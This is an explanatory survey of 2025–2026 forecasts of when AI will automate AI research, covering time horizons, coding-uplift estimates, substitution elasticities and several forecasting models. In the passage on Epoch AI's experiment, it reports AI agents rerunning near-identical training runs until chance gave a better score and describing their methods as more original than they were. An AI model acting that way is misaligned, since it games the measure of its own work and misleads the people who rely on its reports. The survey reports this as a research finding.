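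The measurements are also becoming less precise, because AI can now do nearly all of METR's tasks and few of them are long enough to distinguish between the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at recent rates.

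The horizon also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with the horizon on METR's tasks, it is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks. METR's figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary coding work at these companies, though the trend would be the same if the ratio between the two horizons stayed constant.

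There is good evidence that the trend has become steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's revised measurements, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in METR's earlier estimate. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures, apparently because of models trained to reason. The blog post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

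### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. It prefers the one based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The simplest version assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubled every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

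Changing one number at a time shows which estimates matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Time left | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
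| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The result depends least on the uplift needed, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. He set the uplift needed at 20, below the full model's median of 32 for an automated coder, because AI can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people and still be worth using.

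A comment on the August update objects that speeding up human programmers by any amount doesn't show that AI could work without them. The model's equation supports this. With ρ at −2, unlimited AI on 86% of coding tasks would be enough for a 20-fold uplift, while people still did the rest. The full model handles this by extending the logistic curve until AI can do every task, but the date then depends on the curve's shape near the top, where there is no data.

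In the third method, forecasters estimate how much revenue the leading AI company would have when it first had an automated coder, then work back to the capabilities needed. They measure capabilities by the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

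All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method and all three methods share the same assumptions about compute and research. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

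### Evidence on uplift

Estimates of how much AI helps programmers differ widely, even for similar dates:

| Evidence | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 experienced developers | February–June 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% less time (uplift of 1.22) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time (uplift of 1.04) |
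| Anthropic survey of heavy users | September 2025 | Uplift of 1.25 |
| Survey of 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | 1.4–2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | Uplift of 4 |

METR ran both trials. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. This is the best design on the list, but developers' enthusiasm for AI undermined the second trial. As METR (2026) explains, some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made all of these problems worse. METR considers the results a likely lower bound on the speedup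 from AI. They are also imprecise, since the confidence intervals for both groups include a slowdown of 9%.

Surveys avoid these problems, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In the first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work in its survey of technical workers. AI can greatly speed up a task, such as building an interactive chart, that someone wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

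The survey also gives two very different growth rates. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The gain (the multiplier minus 1) therefore doubled about every seven months in the year to March 2026, but the forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. If coding uplift started at 2 in March 2026 and its gain grew at these rates, it would reach 20 in August 2028 at the faster rate or in mid-2033 at the slower one. The choice of rate could by itself account for most of the disagreement about dates.

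Kokotajlo's faster growth rate relies on Anthropic's surveys. The surveyed figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the amount above 1) doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The group argues that staff may exaggerate, but this affects the growth rate only if they exaggerate more over time.

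That argument would be stronger if Anthropic had asked similar people each time. The September figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of its coding tool, while the April figure is a geometric mean from a later survey, which METR describes as a 130-person poll on Slack. The September figure also has a large effect on the growth rate, because subtracting one from it leaves a gain of only 0.25. If the figure had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain would have doubled 2.6 times in seven months instead of 3.6.

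### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa wrote his model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. He leaves out time horizons and research taste, and uses three equations:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

growth rate of S = research output · S^(−β)

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v · ln(C · S / E)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v determines how quickly f rises. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find.

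As in the economists' task models, people move to the tasks AI can't do, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining one by a hundred. Kwa assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another at all and that AI never automates every task. Both assumptions are more conservative than those of the larger model.

A rough calculation that leaves out the feedback from automation comes close to Kwa's result. Suppose that at the start of 2026 AI could do 37.5% of AI research, the middle of Kwa's range, and that 1/v is 3. Raising that share to 99% takes about 6.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Kwa expects software efficiency to grow fivefold a year at first and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in about six years, around the start of 2032. Kwa's full model also gives a median of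 2032. In it, automation speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find, and growth in compute and staff slows after 2029.

The predicted date is most sensitive to β and v. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. In his own model, a later date would require both a high β and slow automation. But his parameter ranges are educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the project. The model probably can't be tested against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Like the AI Futures Model, it also leaves out any effect of the wider economy on AI progress.

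### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's model from the time of *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

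Kokotajlo had made two main changes. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Arithmetic roughly reproduces his new date. At the old rate, the time horizon would double about 8.5 times between the end of 2025 and late 2029. The lower requirement removes 1.6 of those doublings, and the remaining 6.9 take 28 months at the new rate, which gives a date of spring 2028.

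The August update changed the dates only slightly. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in that update, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90% to allow for what it left out. The group also said that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

The largest revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's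 version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a much larger uplift for researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She now works at METR but had no part in the investigation.) Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour then has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the uplift at around 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff had informally reported.

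Both models would have predicted an uplift this large much later. With Kokotajlo's August medians, coding uplift would reach 10 in December 2027. In METR's smaller model, an uplift of 10 means that AI can do 90% of AI research, which happens in early 2029 under the settings used in the calculation above.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher give these results:

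| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

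The earliest date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. When the group also required the runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation for the model's error, so its predictions of what happens next may also be misleading.

The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the change, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the step that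 matters most for the new forecasts.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially endorsed METR's findings but later concluded that forecasters had reacted too strongly. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

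Tadepalli's other objection applies even if METR is right about Anthropic. Automating AI research would quickly produce AI that can do all other cognitive work only if progress in other fields doesn't depend on data that is slow to collect. The AI Futures Model assumes that this last step is mostly more of the same research, and measurements from inside an AI company can't test that assumption.

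## Whether AI labour can replace researchers and experiments (2025–2026)

Once AI does much of the work of AI research, further progress depends on whatever else the research needs. Cunningham and colleagues describe four possible shortages: human labour for tasks that people still have to do, and computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models.

Substitution within AI research affects the forecast date more directly than substitution in the rest of the economy. AI that does half of all office work raises incomes, and some of that money pays for chips, but the chip industry needs years to build new factories. Better algorithms improve the next model without any new factory. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with algorithms contributing threefold, and full automation is six orders of magnitude away, it takes about five and a half years to get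 there. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the algorithms' contribution would rise to ninefold a year and total growth to 36-fold, cutting the wait to just under four years. Davidson's sensitivity test found that σ between research tasks, but not σ in ordinary production, was among the seven most important parameters.

Research involves two elasticities of substitution: how well AI that can do some research tasks substitutes for the people who do the rest, and how well research labour, whether human or artificial, makes up for a shortage of experiments. Both matter because a company could automate every researcher and still lack the chips to test new ideas.

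### Labour in place of experiments

More labour might reduce the need for experiments, since researchers with more time can design each one carefully, drop the unpromising ones and try ideas on small models first. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can only find out which by testing them on large models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity from data on AI companies. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. The elasticity then shows in how the mix changed as prices changed:

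log(compute per employee) = σ · log(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of spending falls.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Whitfill and Wu estimate from this pattern that σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

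The other version counts experiments instead of FLOP. As a company's models grow, its experiments must also grow to be informative about its largest model. If the price of compute halves while the largest model takes ten times as much compute to train, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share on experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the model doesn't allow negative values. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, so adding labour could not make up for a lack of experiments.

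| Data | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the last estimate falls below 1, but with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could be above or below 1.

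The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This implicitly assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but it did. This is weak evidence against the first version, because they calculated research compute by dividing training compute by three.

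Counting experiments seems closer to how developers work, although the need for full-scale tests is probably weaker than the second version implies. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small experiments with a fixed multiplier, which doesn't affect the estimate of σ. For example, if researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and the bottleneck would ease even if σ were zero.

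### Research with a fixed number of chips

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the supply of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu work out when progress in algorithms then keeps accelerating. In terms of the returns to research (λ/β in the research equation), the conditions are:

- With σ above 1, returns have to exceed 1, the same condition as when experiments need no chips.
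- With σ at exactly 1, returns multiplied by labour's share of research spending have to exceed 1. If labour and compute each receive half, returns have to exceed 2.
- With σ below 1, β has to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if it held, a constant number of human researchers would have produced an explosion without AI. Their estimate of 2.58 therefore allows an explosion if returns are high enough, while their estimate of zero implies that a shortage of experiments would stop it.

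An endless acceleration isn't necessary to bring a forecast date forward, however. A temporary one may be enough, and its size depends on how far σ is below 1. The table uses the CES formula with equal weights on labour and experiments, and holds experiments fixed:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
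| 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.89 | 7 | about 300 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments is 0.89, research effort can rise about 300-fold before the shortage of experiments stops it. For the first few years, a forecaster would hardly be able to distinguish this from an explosion. At an elasticity of 0.5, the increase ends almost immediately.

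Estimates of how faster labour translates into faster progress already differ by about this much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. If progress were proportional to research effort, the guess of five would correspond to a σ of about 0.75 in the formula above, and Anthropic's 40 to about 0.5. Both values are below 1 and well within the uncertainty of Whitfill and Wu's data. The comparison is loose, since overall progress also includes growth in training compute.

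All the data come from a period when people did the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no labour before 2025. Nobody has observed what happens when labour grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same.

### More capable AI and cheaper AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, discusses the other elasticity, between AI and human researchers. He objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

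Tadepalli instead divides AI research into a range of tasks, as the economists do with production, and holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed. Progress can raise capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) or efficiency (the amount of work a chip does on those tasks).

An explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, a growing population of AI researchers does the automated tasks ever faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Research effort then cannot exceed the limit given by the formula in the economists' task models. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce spreads over more tasks, and total effort can never exceed the human and AI workforces combined.

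Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth of research input:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) · growth of research input)

Both have to be above 1. The model needs six inputs. Growth rates are in natural log units, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth a year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
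|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Index for the spread of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli converts time horizons into a share of research work. With the index at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Because the model holds compute fixed, he counts only the part of the trend that comes from software, and gets capability returns of 3.45.

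Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He says this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the combinations, and capability returns were above 1 in 85%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations.

The elasticity σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. In Whitfill and Wu's result, by contrast, σ determines whether an explosion happens. It matters less here because with σ at zero and everything else at its central value, capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still enough for an explosion. Automation in this model moves so fast that the remaining human tasks disappear before they can hold research back for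 long.

That conclusion relies heavily on the task-length index, which Tadepalli estimated from METR's tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours. If the index were 0.52, the bottom of his range, each doubling of the time horizon would automate 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and the capability condition would fail if σ were zero.

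Tadepalli's value for σ also has no direct evidence, since he writes that no estimate of substitution between AI and human researchers exists. He takes 0.61 from GATE, where it describes tasks across the whole economy. He extends the range down to zero partly because of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, although that estimate concerns compute for experiments.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiments. They do enter indirectly through the highest value in the range for research input, 1.15, which counts past growth in computing power for experiments as well as in staff. Using that value lowers efficiency returns to 0.80. If past progress depended on a growing supply of experiments, crediting it all to researchers overstates what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply.

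Even the central case, with returns of 1.07, implies a slow start. In the model's long run, a tenfold rise in cumulative research effort then speeds up progress by only about 17%. With returns of 2.2, near the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval for the tighter of the two limits, the same rise would speed it up about 16-fold. A timeline therefore depends on how far above 1 the returns are, and the efficiency data can't settle that. Three of his four sources put efficiency growth between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, which includes only the improvements from Gundlach and colleagues that work equally well at every scale, puts it at 0.09.

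The model also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, which drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model. Tadepalli treats superhuman skill at a task as the same as doing the task more cheaply.

### AI on whole research projects

Time horizons measure success on tasks that someone else has defined. Two experiments in 2026 instead gave AI an open research question and let it choose the approach.

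*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method. The target was a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to the paper on it. Each had to find a method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

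GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both described their methods as more original than they were. A developer would have to check all such work by hand, which reduces the human time that automation is supposed to save.

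Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by partly reconstructing the published method from memory, but still fell short of the original result. The models therefore had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

Epoch AI set a demanding standard by choosing a method that was already known to work. Many human projects with the same budget would also have failed to match that method. And a test against a single method can't show how AI would do across the field.

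Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers. One gave it 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

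The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

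These failures also bear on whether AI labour can make up for scarce experiments. It could do so mainly by choosing experiments carefully, which is what the agents did worst. Adding more AI researchers with this weakness would only waste computing time faster.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. Agents have beaten experts at tasks with a clear score, such as making small language models train faster. If most progress comes from such work, AI could speed up progress a lot without being able to write a good conference paper.

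Both experiments are also becoming outdated quickly. Developers have since released stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's 26% estimate

Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

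To calculate this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale designed by Epoch AI. According to Tadepalli, the categories are weighted by the staff time they take. He couldn't use the data in his own model because Anthropic published only the totals.

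The 26% is a share of work and doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. It can also rise suddenly. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the higher category. And if tasks are weighted by current working hours, those that AI has made very quick count for little, so the figure may understate how much has changed.

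By the limit formula, unlimited AI on 26% of tasks would raise research labour at most 2.2-fold if σ is 0.61, and 1.35-fold if σ is zero. Cotra estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is about tenfold. If she is right, most of the gain must come from AI making people much faster at tasks they still lead. Otherwise, the uplift is smaller and something else explains part of Anthropic's faster progress. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

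People may already be the scarce input at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

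## Which assumptions move the date: the two approaches compared

The models in the previous sections together have dozens of parameters, but a short hand calculation shows which ones matter most for the date. Like the anchors method, it starts by dividing the number of orders of magnitude remaining by the number gained each year.

The table uses figures from *GATE* for the gap between current training compute and the compute required. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The table then applies two growth rates for effective compute, the 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) that Cotra and Davidson expected and the 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) measured later.

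| Training requirement (FLOP) | Distance | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 7.3 OOMs | 13.1 (2038) | 7.1 (2032) |
| 10^36.5 | 10.8 OOMs | 19.4 (2044) | 10.5 (2035) |
| 10^41 | 15.3 OOMs | 27.5 (2052) | 14.9 (2039) |

Correcting the growth rate moves the middle date by nine years. Raising the requirement from lowest to highest moves the date by 14 years at the slower rate and by eight at the faster one. The requirement matters less when growth is fast because each extra order of magnitude takes about one year instead of nearly two.

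Astral Codex Ten concluded that the choice of anchor hardly mattered compared with algorithmic progress. That is fair for Cotra's final average, where the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, but less true for someone who has to pick one anchor. The short- and medium-horizon anchors are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than three years to close even at the measured growth rate. Moving across GATE's whole range shifts the date by almost as much as the error in the growth rate does.

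The requirement could also be higher than most of these figures. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone might put it closer to a third. She gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, but thought 25% could be defensible. Someone who adopted both alternative estimates would have a median close to the evolution anchor, around 10^41 FLOP. That is about six orders of magnitude above the median Davidson attributed to her, and would take about six more years to reach at the measured rate.

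Growth could also be faster than the measured rate, which would make the middle date earlier. The measured rate includes threefold progress in algorithms each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, uses models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. If the most advanced models improved that quickly too, and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the middle date would be between 2029 and 2031. These rates are probably too high for a forecast of the frontier, because developers who are catching up know which methods worked and can train on the output of a stronger model.

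### Adding help from AI

In an economic model, AI that can do part of the work speeds up progress toward AI that can do all of it. The hand calculation can include this effect for the last four orders of magnitude, Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Suppose AI can do 20% of software research at the start of that gap and gains another 20 percentage points with each order of magnitude. Suppose also that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and that software would grow threefold a year without AI's help.

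If AI does unlimited work on a share f of research tasks and people move to the others, research labour rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), the limit in the economists' task models. Progress speeds up by less than labour does, so the calculation raises this factor to the power of λ, estimated at 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish.

With σ at 0.61 and AI able to do 20% of research, labour rises 1.76-fold and software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.76^0.4, or 1.25. Software then gains 0.60 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48. Physical compute adds 0.56, for a total of 1.15, so the first order of magnitude takes 0.87 years. The other three work the same way:

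| Share of research AI can do | Software speedup, σ = 0.2 | Software speedup, σ = 0.61 | Years without AI's help | Years, σ = 0.2 | Years, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 1.29 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 1.58 | 2.54 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 5.13 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 3.87 | 3.15 | 2.50 |

The crossing takes about 3.9 years without feedback, 3.2 years with σ at 0.2, and 2.5 years with σ at 0.61. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.61 brings the date forward by about eight months. Feedback shortens the total wait from the start of 2025 from 10.5 years to 9.8 years with the lower σ, or 9.1 years with the higher one.

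The speedups at σ = 0.61 are close to Davidson's guesses. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.3 once it had automated 20% of the cognitive tasks involved, and by a factor of 1.8 at 40%.

Feedback has a much larger effect in Davidson's full model, however. He reports a median of 2043 for full automation, compared with 2053 for the anchors method with the same distribution of requirements, so the economic part of his model brings the date forward by ten years. He attributes the difference to higher spending on the largest training run, help from AI, and the option of using enormous amounts of compute to run a model that is slightly too weak. In his model AI also improves chips and raises income, effects that are not included in the hand calculation. He also started from slower growth, which left a longer wait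 for AI to shorten.

### What the small model leaves out

The calculation is too generous to AI in three ways, and correcting any of them makes σ matter even less.

It doesn't allow for discoveries getting harder as software gets ahead of its usual path. If each tenfold lead over that path cuts the growth rate by about half, as GATE's β of 0.32 implies, the crossing takes 3.4 years with σ at 0.2 and 2.9 years with σ at 0.61.

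A shortage of chips for experiments may also limit software progress. If it capped progress at twice the usual speed, the times would be 3.2 and 2.9 years, and the difference would shrink to about three months. In the uncapped calculation with σ at 0.61, software improves five times as fast as usual in the last stretch, which would be hard to achieve if researchers had to wait for large test runs.

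The limit formula also assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour. If AI instead does only as much work on each task it has learned as people do on each remaining task, no task is scarcer than another, and the crossing takes 3.3 years whatever the value of σ.

Other omissions could make the crossing faster. AI could design better chips, attract more investment, or choose research directions better than any person. A much higher σ would also shorten the crossing, to only 1.1 years at 0.87, the top of the range in Knoblach and colleagues' review. But that result requires research labour to rise more than 200,000-fold while people still do a fifth of the tasks, and all that labour to be useful with the available chips. A forecast based on that value would need very strong evidence.

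### Why substitution matters more for output

The same change in σ has a much larger effect on the economy. The next table combines the labour limit with GATE's production function, in which output rises with labour to the power of 0.65 when the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. It shows how many times output could rise, at most, compared with an economy where AI does nothing:

| Share of all tasks AI can do | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.61 |
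|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 14 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 45 |

When AI can do 80% of tasks, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.61 allows almost four times as much output. The same change moved the calculated arrival date eight months earlier.

As in Davidson's model, σ doesn't change the size of the training run that AI needs to learn a task. It affects output directly, but it affects the date only through the speed of research, and most of the growth in effective compute would happen anyway.

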